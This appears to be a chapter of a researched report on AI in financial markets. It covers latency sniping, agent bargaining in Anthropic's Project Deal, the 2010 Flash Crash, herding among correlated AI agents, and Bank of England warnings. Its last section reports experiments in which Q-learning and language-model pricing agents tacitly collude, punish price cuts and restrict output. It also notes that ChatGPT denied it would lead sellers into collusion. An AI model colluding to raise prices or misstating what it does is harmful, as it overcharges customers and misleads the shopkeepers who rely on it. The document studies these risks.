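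Unplanned differences in data delays at China's Shenzhen Stock Exchange give better evidence of cause and effect. The exchange sends out order data through several channels, and the rush at the opening delays all of them by several seconds, but some recover sooner than others. On 20 October 2025, for example, the delay fell below three seconds for one group of shares 38 seconds after the opening, and for another group after 47 seconds. Three seconds matters because most small investors see a new snapshot of the order book only about that often, so a trader with faster data has an advantage over them. *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two groups during the gap between their recoveries on 24 trading days.

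Faster data increased adverse selection against suppliers of standing offers by about 0.65 basis points in the following second. Unusually wide spreads became about 3 percentage points more common, but the average spread did not detectably change. Prices also became very slightly more accurate. The harm was small, and it may be larger in Shenzhen than elsewhere. Investors there generally cannot resell shares on the day they buy them, which makes continuous market making difficult and gives fast firms more reason to trade against other people's offers.

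### When some traders know more

A market maker also loses to customers who know something it doesn't. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom set out the standard theory in 1985, and the arithmetic is the same as for sniping. Suppose one customer in ten knows whether an asset is about to rise or fall by 10 cents. If the half-spread is h cents, the market maker loses 10 − h to that customer and earns h from each of the other nine. It breaks even when 9h = 10 − h, so the half-spread is again 1 cent.

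If better analysis lets three customers in ten predict the move, the condition becomes 7h = 3 × (10 − h), and the half-spread rises to 3 cents. Some of the ordinary customers will decide that trading is no longer worth it. If three of the seven leave, the market maker has to charge the remaining four enough to cover its losses to the same three informed traders, and the half-spread rises to about 4.3 cents. More may then leave. In bad enough cases only informed traders are left, and the market maker has no reason to stay. Aldridge notes a theoretical result from 1992 that auctions held at intervals can keep working despite differences in knowledge that would shut down a continuous market, because they pool many orders.

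Informed trading makes prices more accurate, a benefit that sniping mostly lacks. An analyst who finds out that a company is in trouble and sells its shares moves the price closer to what the company is worth, and the profit pays for the research. Sniping makes the price accurate only a few microseconds sooner. AI systems that read company filings fall in between. The filings are public, but drawing the right conclusion from 300 pages takes skill, and a system that does it in a minute might move the price hours before human readers would.

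Sniping may also reduce how much research investors do. Ibikunle and colleagues measured how much of the news in a company's earnings had reached its share price before the announcement. A typical increase in fast firms' trading against standing offers was associated with 18% less of the news reaching the price early, while the same increase in their market making was associated with 9% more. Trading costs seem to explain part of the difference, since research is worth less to an investor who has to pay more to act on it.

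### Will AI traders be the better-informed side?

Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Trading*, worked out mathematically when AI traders would earn more than humans. In their model, humans and AI traders repeatedly trade one asset. Each human receives a private but imprecise signal of the asset's value. The AI traders receive no signal and use Q-learning to find a rule for how much to buy or sell at each price. A third group trades at random, which moves the price for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.

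Although the AI traders start with different settings, they all learn the same rule, which is the best one available to a trader without private information. With this rule, an AI can earn more than humans who rely only on their own signals and ignore the price, because the price combines the signals of everyone who trades. This happens only when there is little random trading and the humans' signals are moderately accurate. If the signals are very accurate, the humans are better informed than the AI, and if they are very poor, the price contains little for the AI to learn from. A fully rational human, who uses both the signal and the price, always earns more than the AI.

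Competition limits the machines' profits further. Because they follow the same rule, they buy at the same moments and push up the price they pay, so each machine's profit falls towards zero as their number grows. Sophisticated humans expect the machines to learn and hold back some of their own trades, which leaves the machines less to exploit.

The finding that the rational human wins depends heavily on the assumption that only humans have private information. Trading firms can give their AI systems data that no rival has, and an LLM agent can read far more public documents than any analyst, so the informed trader in the model might well be an AI system. The crowding result seems more likely to hold in practice, because agents that use the same language model and read the same news would probably compete away one another's profits wherever their knowledge comes from.

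### Unequal agents at the bargaining table

When two agents bargain in private, the price depends on how well each negotiates, whereas on an exchange a weak agent can at least buy at the same displayed price as a strong one. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested private bargaining in December 2025 by running a classified-ads market for 69 of its employees. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, each person had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and at what price, and then agents did all the haggling on the company's Slack.

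The agents traded in four parallel runs of the market, but people exchanged goods based on only one of them. TechWyse's *Anthropic’s Project Deal Ran AI Agents as Buyers and Sellers* explains that everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, in two of the runs. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Without random assignment, the people with the stronger agent might also have had better things to sell.

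Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $21 each. People whose agent was Opus got objectively better results than those with a weaker agent, who did not notice that they were doing worse. The training company Enterprise DNA puts the advantage for sellers at $2.68 an item, which would be around an eighth of the average price.

This was one small market among colleagues, with little at stake, and future gaps between people's agents could be larger or smaller. It is still worrying that people didn't notice they were losing. In the theory of adverse selection, customers who keep losing eventually leave, which gives those who run the market a reason to treat them better. Customers who don't know they are losing have no reason to leave or to pay for a better agent. The problem should be worst where there is no public price for comparison, as when people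 negotiate over a used car or a salary.

### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Budish and colleagues propose to end the speed race with frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects sealed orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then executes them together at one price. Orders that arrive within the same interval count as simultaneous.

This protects the stale offer at $100.01 in two ways. If the news breaks halfway through an interval, the market maker has 50 milliseconds to cancel, far more than it needs. If it still fails to cancel, its four rivals have to outbid one another for the same shares. A bid of $100.05 loses to a bid of $100.06, so the price rises towards $100.10 and the market maker sells at close to the true value. A sniper with a 10-microsecond lead over the market maker can use it only if the news breaks in the last 10 microseconds of an interval, which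 is one ten-thousandth of the time. In a letter to the US derivatives regulator, Budish and colleagues added that batching would let market makers offer more shares and would suit computers better, since continuous markets are designed as if computers were infinitely fast.

The main objection is that no trade can take place between auctions, so news has to wait to reach the price. Aldridge reviews evidence from places that have tried auctions of this kind:

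| Market | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 2010–2014 | The exchange shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5 | Market quality improved overall, with mixed effects on the accuracy of prices |
| Taiwan, 2020 | The exchange replaced the auctions with continuous trading | Small and medium-sized companies' shares became easier to trade and more accurately priced, with little change for large ones; individual investors in smaller shares lost more to fast traders |
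| Europe, reviewed in 2019 | Several venues ran periodic auctions alongside continuous markets | 99.9% of orders took their price from other markets |

None of these is a good test of the proposal. Taiwan's shortest interval was five seconds, 50 times the proposed tenth of a second. Its experience shows that waiting several seconds is costly, but an average wait of a twentieth of a second might cost investors very little. The European auctions mostly took their prices from continuous markets, so they cannot show how well auctions would set prices without those markets. The losses of individual investors after Taiwan's switch do support the claim that batching protects slow traders.

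The best interval between batches is hard to determine even in theory. The blockchain Ethereum, for example, processes a batch of transactions every 12 seconds. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites one analysis in which faster batches reduce the losses of those who supply standing liquidity, and a simulation in which one-second batches make arbitrage trades between exchanges more than six times as common. Both results can be true if the individual trades become much smaller.

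A speed bump is a milder remedy that keeps continuous trading but delays incoming orders. IEX also delays cancellations, so the delay alone would not help a market maker win a race against a sniper. It does protect orders pegged to prices on other exchanges, because IEX's computers can adjust them immediately, before a sniper's order arrives. Other exchanges have proposed delaying only the orders that trade against standing offers. This would give market makers a head start on every cancellation, but critics object that market makers could then display attractive prices and withdraw them just before anyone could trade.

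Speed bumps seem to discourage fast trading. Ibikunle and colleagues estimate that it fell after the exchange NYSE Amex introduced a delay in 2017, though that alone does not show that investors paid less. Speed bumps may also shift costs to other exchanges. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* describes a model in which a delay at one exchange concentrates informed traders on its faster competitor, where market makers would then have to widen their spreads.

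Neither remedy does much to reduce the advantage of better-informed traders. In a batch auction, a trader with a better estimate of an asset's value still profits at other traders' expense. If AI systems come to differ more in what they can work out than in how fast they react, holding orders for a tenth of a second will do little to protect other traders.

Exchanges also have little reason to adopt batch auctions. a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets* summarises a talk in which Budish argued that modern stock exchanges make their money from selling data and speed rather than from trading fees. Batch auctions would make an advantage of microseconds worthless, so an exchange that adopted them would lose part of its business. *CME achieves ultra-low latency in Globex cloud migration test* (Bulusu, October 2026) reported that CME had tested its trading platform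 in the cloud and achieved faster round trips, which suit high-frequency traders.

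## How machines that react alike can turn a shock into a crash

Racing for stale prices costs investors a little on every trade. Crashes are rarer but can cost far more. They can happen when falling prices make many programs sell at once, which pushes prices down further and sets off more selling.

### How a fall feeds on itself

Suppose bad news lowers share prices by 2%, and each 1% fall triggers selling that lowers prices by a further g%. If g is 0.5, the first fall of 2% causes another of 1%, which causes another of 0.5%, and so on. The falls add up to:

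total fall = shock × (1 + g + g² + g³ + …) = shock / (1 − g)

With g = 0.5 the total is 4%, twice the original shock. With g = 0.9 it is 20%, ten times the shock. If g is 1 or more, the rounds of selling never shrink, and prices keep falling until new buyers arrive or the exchange halts trading.

To see where g comes from, suppose a fund has 100 of its own money, borrows another 100, and must hold shares worth twice its own money. When shares fall by 1%, its holding drops from 200 to 198 and its own money from 100 to 98. It must now hold 196 of shares, so it sells 2, or about 1% of its holding. If funds like this own 10% of the market, together they sell 0.1% of all shares. If that much selling lowers prices by 0.5%, then g is 0.5.

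The value of g would rise to 0.9 if liquidity dried up enough for the same sale to lower prices by 0.9%, or to 1 if the same funds owned 20% of the market instead of 10%. Each fund is only controlling its own risk, and none can observe g.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) describes two cases of this kind. By October 1987, investors had put $60–90 billion of US shares under portfolio insurance, a formula that limits losses by selling as prices fall. On 19 October, the Dow Jones index fell by about 23%. In August 2007, a group of funds that chose shares by statistical methods turned out to hold similar positions and all sold at the same time.

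### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented crash among trading machines happened on May 6, 2010, and lasted about half an hour. It began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. Staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC for futures and the SEC for shares, reconstructed the crash from trading records. The agencies released the findings in September 2010 as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

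| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | Prices are already volatile and liquidity is thinning. A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge the shares it owns |
| 2:32–2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts. Fast traders and others buy them at first. Some buyers sell shares at the same time to profit from the price gap, which carries the fall into the stock market |
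| 2:41–2:45 | The E-mini falls by more than 5% |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the number that morning. The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini price steadies and begins to recover |
| 2:40–3:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
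| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its level before the drop |

The fund company's program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule is normally cautious because it slows the selling when the market is quiet. But the fast firms that bought the contracts did not want to keep them and quickly sold them on, often to one another. Each resale added to the volume. If 100,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 9,000 in the next. If the fast firms then pass contracts around until the volume reaches 200,000, it sells 18,000, even though no new buyers want to keep them. In *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle (2014) calls this "hot potato" trading and argues that it sped up the sell program. One of the official report's lessons, which the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) reprinted, was that "high trading volume is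 not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity".

A second feedback loop affected individual shares. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level. The falling market triggered these orders when most offers to buy had gone, so the sales pushed prices down further and triggered more stop-loss orders. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, noted that shares in the consultancy Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures had begun to recover. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in Accenture, but orders went to other venues that had not slowed it. The venues later cancelled the most extreme trades.

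### The dispute over the cause

CME Group (2010) objected to the official report's focus on one seller. It pointed out that the seller's 75,000 contracts were a genuine hedge and made up 1.3% of the day's volume, and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. It put more weight on pessimism in the market that day. That pessimism surely mattered, but the 9% figure is weak evidence that the seller had little effect. Much of the volume was intermediaries passing the same contracts between themselves, so a seller with a small share of the volume could still account for a large share of the selling that somebody had to absorb.

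Other researchers have questioned the official account. The data company Nanex argued that the program only placed offers and waited for buyers, so it could hardly have driven the price down. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of its orders waited for buyers and half traded immediately. They also suggested that the usual link between the prices of the futures and the largest index fund may have broken down. US authorities later accused a trader in London of adding to the selling pressure by placing large orders without intending to trade.

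*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that the high-frequency firms, which many people blamed for the crash, did not change their behaviour during it, although slower market makers did. The paper used records of every E-mini trade by account for the day of the crash and the three days before it. During the crash, as earlier in the week, the high-frequency firms bought as prices rose and sold as prices fell, over periods of seconds.

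The fast firms were also too small to stop the fall. The combined net holdings of all the intermediaries, fast and slow, never exceeded 6,000 contracts, while the program was meant to sell more than twelve times that number. An intermediary holds contracts only until a longer-term buyer appears, and few appeared until prices had fallen a long way.

On this evidence, the crash came from several simple programs with different rules, each of which made the others' situation worse. None of them was learning, and the chain reaction did not depend on their sharing a model. The crash is good evidence that feedback between machines can empty an order book in minutes, but much weaker evidence about what happens when thousands of agents make decisions in the same way.

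### Many agents with one opinion

A monoculture is a market in which many participants rely on the same or similar models, so that their actions and errors coincide. The danger is clearest in the size of their combined orders. Suppose each of N agents places a daily order that varies around zero with standard deviation s, with purchases counting as positive and sales as negative. If the correlation between any two agents' orders is ρ, the average order has a standard deviation of:

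s × √[ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) / N ]

For 1,000 independent agents, ρ is 0 and the result is about 0.03s, because almost all the purchases and sales cancel out. With a correlation of 0.3, the result is about 0.55s, or 17 times as large. If each agent typically buys or sells 10 shares, the typical overall imbalance is about 320 shares for the independent agents and about 5,500 for the correlated ones.

Adding more agents does not solve the problem if their orders are correlated. If each agent's order has a standard deviation of s, the average order of a million independent agents has a standard deviation of only 0.001s. With a correlation of ρ = 0.3 between agents' orders, it is still 0.55s, because it can never fall below s√ρ. However many of these correlated agents there are, their average order varies at least as much as the average order of about three independent traders.

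Kohli estimates how much overlap there might be among agents that advise ordinary investors. In September 2026 one provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use, so the chance that two random users share a provider is about 66%. Models from different providers also tend to agree. Kohli puts the common part at 48% of the variation in what models conclude, a figure taken from a market simulation by Ross and colleagues, who found that the overlap grows as models become more capable. Kohli then assumes that 40% of the variation in agents' views comes from clients' personal circumstances. The average correlation between two clients' agents is therefore:

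0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49

Millions of such agents would have about as much diversity of opinion as two independent investors. If users were spread across a huge number of providers, the 0.66 would shrink to almost zero, but the correlation would still be 0.29, so the agents would be as diverse as three and a half independent investors.

The figure of two is a rough estimate. It is based on chatbot use, which is a poor guide to which models manage money, and it rises to 2.7 when Kohli uses shares of spending by businesses instead. The 40% figure is a guess. But more providers would still help only a little, as long as different companies' models reach similar conclusions.

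### A model of automated wealth management

Kohli simulated AI agents managing portfolios for many clients to test whether such agents seriously threaten the whole market, and found no simple answer.

The simulated market has 20 large US companies. Kohli created new histories of their underlying returns by shuffling blocks of real daily returns from 1990 to 2022. Each agent bases its view of every share on a consensus common to all providers, its own provider's interpretation, and the client's circumstances. It also expects recent trends to continue. It shifts the client's money towards the shares it prefers, but updates these choices only when the client opens a conversation, which clients do more often after large market moves.

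A separate risk check runs every day. Half the agents have a volatility target, which cuts holdings when prices swing more widely. Three in ten have a drawdown rule, which halves the client's holdings after a loss of 15%. Agents carry out the resulting trades immediately, and their combined orders move prices.

Kohli measures the damage as the five-day fall in the index caused by the agents' own trading, at the level exceeded only in the worst 1% of periods. This fall is 0.62% when agents manage 1% of the market, 1.41% when they manage 5%, and 2.16% when they manage 15%. The agents cause 1.5 to 1.9 times as much damage as a traditional automated adviser that has the same opinions but reviews each client once a month, on staggered days.

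Making the models more diverse did not help. Kohli compared several changes to the system when agents manage 5% of the market:

| Change | Effect on the worst five-day falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular providers instead of one dominant provider | No measurable change |
| Spreading each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| Giving clients' risk rules different settings | 52% smaller |
| Both of the last two, plus a cap on agents' trading after heavy flows | 63% smaller |

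A shared opinion is usually about which shares are better than others. If every agent prefers one company to another, they all sell the second to buy the first, which can badly distort both prices but takes little money out of the market as a whole. Shared risk rules, by contrast, make every client sell everything at once. These rules also respond to the same public prices, so two agents with unrelated models will still sell on the same day if their clients have the same volatility target.

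Shared models do matter when the shared opinion is about the whole market. In another test, Kohli gave agents a false pessimistic signal for five days. When only the dominant provider, which served 80% of clients, received the signal, the index fell by about 1.05% at its lowest. When only one of ten equal providers received it, the index fell by 0.19%. Diversity therefore limits the damage from one provider's mistake or from an attack on it. When every provider received the signal, the index fell by a little over 1.2% however many providers there were.

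Kohli derives the same multiplier as above, shock / (1 − g), for selling that follows losses. Here g depends on the agents' share of the market, how many of them follow the rule, how much they sell, and how far their sales move the price. But g stays small in the full simulation, partly because the price effect of selling grows with the square root of the amount sold. Four times as much selling lowers the price only twice as far, so each further round of sales does less harm. Even after Kohli removed this damping effect and gave every agent a risk rule, the estimated g reached only 0.06, which would enlarge a shock by about 6%. Most of the damage comes from agents initially selling together, and comparatively little from the further sales this triggers.

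The agents did the most harm in fast crashes. Kohli replayed the 2020 Covid crash, in which these shares lost 39.7% from peak to trough, and added agents that managed 10% of the market. The agents deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. In a replay of the much slower collapse of 2008, they reduced the fall by 1.5 percentage points because they sold early and started buying again before the bottom.

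These numbers are rough. Kohli's agents follow formulas and are not language models. The simulation also leaves out arbitrageurs, who would make real falls smaller if they bought during forced selling and larger if they sold ahead of it. Kohli notes that trading by such agents does "not yet exist at scale", so nobody can check the model against real examples. The explanation for why shared rules matter more than shared opinions is more convincing than any particular percentage. It also fits the 1987 crash, when a common selling formula caused the harm even though the sellers didn't share a forecast.

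### Do language models herd?

Experiments with real language models give mixed results, partly because researchers use "herding" for two different things. Traders may copy, ignoring their own information to follow the crowd, or they may react alike, making the same decision separately because they reason in the same way.

Language models seem to copy other traders less than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve repeated classic herding experiments with language models as the traders. Each trader receives private information about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. The models relied mainly on their private information and followed the crowd less often than human participants had. They could still herd when the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit, because following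 the crowd is sometimes the best decision.

Agents that don't copy each other would make bubbles less likely if each had different information, but thousands of copies of one model reading the same news all have the same information. Suppose a trader reads the news correctly 70% of the time. If 1,000 traders read it independently, the majority will almost certainly be right. If they are 1,000 copies that make identical mistakes, all of them will be wrong 30% of the time, even though none copied another.

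There is some evidence of this second kind of herding. Alejandro Lopez-Lira, a finance professor at the University of Florida, built a simulated stock market in which language models trade through an order book. The models competently followed instructions to act as value investors or market makers, so similar instructions can lead to similar trades. In the Risk.net article *Academic warns of systemic risk from AI-powered trading*, Lopez-Lira describes the models' "very strange, correlated trading behaviour". Kohli also cites a finding that language models' forecasts follow recent returns about three times as strongly as people's do. In a market full of such forecasters, most would tend to expect further falls after every fall.

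Paul Kedrosky described two more simulations at the Atlanta Fed conference in May 2026. In the first, language models faced seven disguised versions of past financial crises, from the Great Depression onwards. They reacted too strongly to minor problems and too weakly to serious ones. Reacting weakly to serious problems might make them less likely to panic, but also slower to cut risk while there was still time. In the second, algorithms that monitor the whole market and adapt to it began to move together once they made up about 6% of it, and a series of crises followed. Kohli found no such tipping point with agents managing up to 15% of the market. Kedrosky presented the work as purely experimental and gave few details of how the algorithms trade, so the 6% threshold deserves little weight for now.

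The type of AI also matters. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), Sophia Kazinnik discussed simulations of investors who must decide whether to take their money out of a fund before others do. The fund has to sell assets to pay those who leave, so a rush of withdrawals can itself cause a crash. Q-learning agents were strongly biased towards leaving early when conditions were uncertain, although in theory the uncertainty should not have mattered. Language models dealt with the uncertainty well but did not coordinate with one another. A regulator who tested only one kind of agent could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

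### Hall's warning about "deep trading agents"

Jonathan Hall, a former trader, sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) warned that deep trading agents, neural networks that choose and carry out trading strategies themselves, could make markets more efficient in good times but more brittle in bad ones.

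According to this argument, a network that values assets better than people do will earn more, so investors will give it more money and human traders will leave. As more money follows the same strategy, each trade becomes less profitable, and firms have to borrow more to keep up their returns. A surprise then does more damage, because borrowers have to sell after losses that investors without debt could wait out.

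Hall had seen something like this before. The hedge fund LTCM, whose founders included Nobel prize winners, made large profits in the mid-1990s, and banks and other funds hired mathematicians to do much the same. After Russia's financial crisis in 1998, LTCM almost collapsed, and the Federal Reserve coordinated a rescue.

Neural networks may add another weakness. In one experiment, researchers imperceptibly altered the pixels of a photograph of a panda, and a network then classified the photograph as a gibbon with high confidence. Hall asks whether a tiny change in prices could likewise turn a "buy" into a "strong sell". A manager would not know whether the network had made a mistake or detected something important. Hall also worries that some agents might learn to worsen instability in order to profit from it.

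The argument depends most on whether firms would end up with similar systems, as Hall expects. Human traders differ partly because none of them can take in everything, and those differences help a market absorb surprises. Hall sees little financial reason to back an alternative once everyone agrees on the best design and the machines can read all the available data.

This part is open to doubt, and Hall called it an intuition. When many traders follow the same strategy without colluding, its profits shrink, as happened to the identical AI traders in *The Limits of AI Trading*. That gives a trading firm a good reason to find data or methods that nobody else has. The reason would be weaker if the traders learned to keep profits high together, as AI traders did in another simulation Hall cites, which was run by some of the same researchers. Hall accepts that AI could at first make markets more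 diverse. The argument seems stronger for small investors, who pick a popular app without knowing how many others use the same model and earn nothing extra by being different.

Hall stressed in 2024 that these were possible future risks, not ones already visible in the market. In October 2025 Hall told members of the UK parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, according to Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In November 2026 Hall again warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

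### The Bank of England's view in 2026

The Bank spent much of 2026 trying to measure the risk. In April, Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the Bank had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge of taking a "wait-and-see" approach and was running simulations. In June its deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same triggers, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. The Bank is also working with the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, on Project Logos, in which AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market.

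The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, individually and in groups, and that common technologies and suppliers are tying financial firms more closely together. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) summarises the committee's concern that agents responding to similar information could speed up movements of bank deposits as well as investments, even when every system does what its owner intended.

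The danger to bank deposits may be less obvious. Banks lend out most of the money savers deposit, and this works partly because savers are slow to move it. An AI agent that checks interest rates every hour and moves its owner's savings to the account with the best rate would be useful to that saver. But if millions of savers had one, a bank could lose much of its funding in an afternoon because of a rumour or a slightly better offer elsewhere.

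The committee judged that the most important parts of the financial system still make only limited use of agents. An October survey by the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, also reported by Business Quarter, shows how cautious firms have been:

| How firms use agents | Share of firms that answered the full survey |
|---|---|
| To support decisions that people control | 80% |
| To take actions within defined limits | 46% |
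| With conditional autonomy | 22% |
| With broad autonomy | 2% |

Markets saw correlated selling in 2026. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* describes how hedge funds that were reducing their borrowing amplified swings in UK government bonds during the conflict in the Middle East. The November report describes a similar episode in French bonds. The Bank blames heavy borrowing and similar strategies, and does not attribute either episode to AI.

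No publicly known crash has come from learning agents or language models reacting alike. They probably don't manage enough money to cause one. The agent accounts at Robinhood held about $250 million in October. The smallest share in Kohli's simulations is 1% of the market, which for US stocks is at least $500 billion. Professional firms may manage much more money with such systems than the Robinhood accounts hold, but outsiders cannot see how much.

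Calm markets would not prove that the risk is small. In one ten-year run of Kohli's simulation, the index's volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when agents managed 15% of the market. A supervisor who watched only ordinary price swings would have had almost no warning of the next sharp fall.

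## How AI sellers and traders learn to collude without agreeing to

Programs can harm a market by competing too little, as well as by selling too heavily at the same moment in a crash. If every seller learns that cutting prices doesn't raise profits, customers keep paying high prices and nothing visibly goes wrong. This is called tacit collusion when the sellers never agreed to it. Learning programs have reached high prices many times in simulated markets, but recent tests suggest that only some of them defend those prices the way a human cartel would.

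### When restraint pays

Suppose two sellers each earn 16 a week while both charge a high price. A seller that cuts its price takes customers from its rival and earns 22 that week. If the rival then cuts its price too, and both stay at the competitive price, each earns 10 a week from then on. Compared with keeping its price high, the first seller earns 6 more in the week of the cut and 6 less in every later week.

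The choice depends on how much the seller cares about later profit. Let δ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that it puts on next week's profit relative to this week's. Keeping the high price forever is worth 16/(1 − δ), while cutting is worth 22 + 10δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when:

δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit) = (22 − 16) / (22 − 10) = 0.5

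*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that both sellers have to meet this condition, so one impatient seller is enough to bring the high price down. The condition also gets harder to meet as the collusive price rises, because undercutting a higher price is more tempting.

The threat of a price war works only if the rival notices the cut. If it notices with probability ρ, the threshold in this example becomes 6/(6 + 6ρ), which is 0.5 when the rival notices every cut, 0.67 when it notices half and 0.8 when it notices a quarter. When everyone can see prices immediately, customers can shop around more easily, but sellers can also catch and punish each other's price cuts more easily.

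Most real firms are patient enough to sustain collusion. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the discount factor δ for one week is about 0.999. Tacit collusion is hard for people mainly because each seller has to guess, without asking, whether the other will follow a price rise and respond to a cut.

### How a Q-learner comes to punish price cuts

A Q-learner can get past this problem by trial and error. The situations in its payoff table can include the prices both sellers charged last week, so it can behave differently after a week of high prices than after its rival undercut it.

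Suppose a seller earns only 4 if it keeps its price high while its rival charges a low one. After enough trials, it learns that answering a low price with a low price earns 10. It then starts matching cuts, and its rival learns that cutting earns less over time than keeping the price high. With δ at 0.95, the high price is worth about 320 in the rival's table, and a cut is worth about 22 + 0.95 × 200 = 212. Neither program has any notion of punishment, but the reply that each has learned has the same effect as a threat. High prices are not certain, because two learners can also get stuck at low prices, earning 10 each, where neither gains by raising its price alone.

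Emilio Calvano and three co-authors published the best-known demonstration of this kind of collusion in 2020. They simulated two sellers of similar products that cost 1 to make. The competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist owning both products would have charged about 1.92. Each seller used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which price earns the most over time. Each algorithm saw only the previous period's prices and valued the next period's profit at 95% of the current period's. Training ended when neither algorithm's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods.

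*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) repeated the experiment. Its learners earned profits 86% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one learner to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price by 1.3 times as much in the next period, and the forced cut lost money. This is good evidence that the second learner was really punishing the cut, because the researchers observed the response directly.

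It is weaker evidence about real shops, because these learners need millions of periods of practice. A seller that changes its price once a day would take more than 2,700 years to reach a million periods. At one change a minute it would take about two years, and its customers, costs and rivals would change in that time. A firm could train the program in a simulator first, but it would have to guess how its rivals behave.

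### Language models skip the long training

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about business, so it can start setting sensible prices within a few dozen rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the market that Calvano and co-authors had used. Each run lasted only 300 periods. Each period, each model received up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. It was not given the formula for demand or told that its rival was a computer. The models could not exchange messages, and their instructions did not mention collusion.

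The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both asked for the highest long-run profit. The first also told the model not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged it to explore, including with risky or aggressive prices, and reminded it that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level under both versions, but the first led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level. When asked, models given the first version also answered that lower prices sell more, so the wording seems to have changed what they focused on.

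Notes about avoiding price wars explain part of the result. The researchers went back to early points in the runs, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set its price again. The price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the gap between the monopoly price and the cost. Inserting a sentence about undercutting instead lowered the price by almost the same amount. The effect is small, but it shows that the models' notes influence their prices.

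A shopkeeper who uses such a model may not know that it behaves this way. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not and that price-fixing is illegal. Honest shopkeepers could all get this same answer and still end up charging their customers too much.

Newer models also tend to price above the competitive level, but not in every test. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the first version with GPT-5.2 and found an average price of 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports weaker results with DeepSeek-V3.1. Under the first version, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. Under the second version, the average price was slightly below the competitive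 level.

### Restricting output and rewriting instructions

In some industries, such as mining or farming, firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price, so firms can collude by producing less. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, tested GPT-4 in a simulated market of this kind, where firms also chose how much to invest in lowering their costs. In nine runs with two firms, average prices ranged from 110% to over 180% of the competitive price. Some firms produced only half as much as they would have under competition.

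Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the models deliberately kept their output low. When GPT-4 played against a simple program, it found the competitive output in every run, whether the program always produced the competitive amount or maximised its immediate profit. Its investment choices were also close to the best available. These results make plain incompetence unlikely, but another language model is harder to learn about than a predictable program. A better test of collusion would be to force one firm to raise its output suddenly and see whether the other punishes it.

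With five firms of different sizes, prices were 12% to 32% above the competitive level. The four largest firms cut their output, while the smallest, with 5% of the market, produced more than it would have under competition and sometimes earned over twice as much profit. When the researchers replaced the two largest firms with programs that maximised immediate profit, prices fell almost to the competitive level. A regulator might therefore need to watch only the biggest firms, although these results come from three runs of each kind.

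Firms can also avoid competing by dividing markets between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms that could sell several goods each concentrated on different ones, without exchanging messages.

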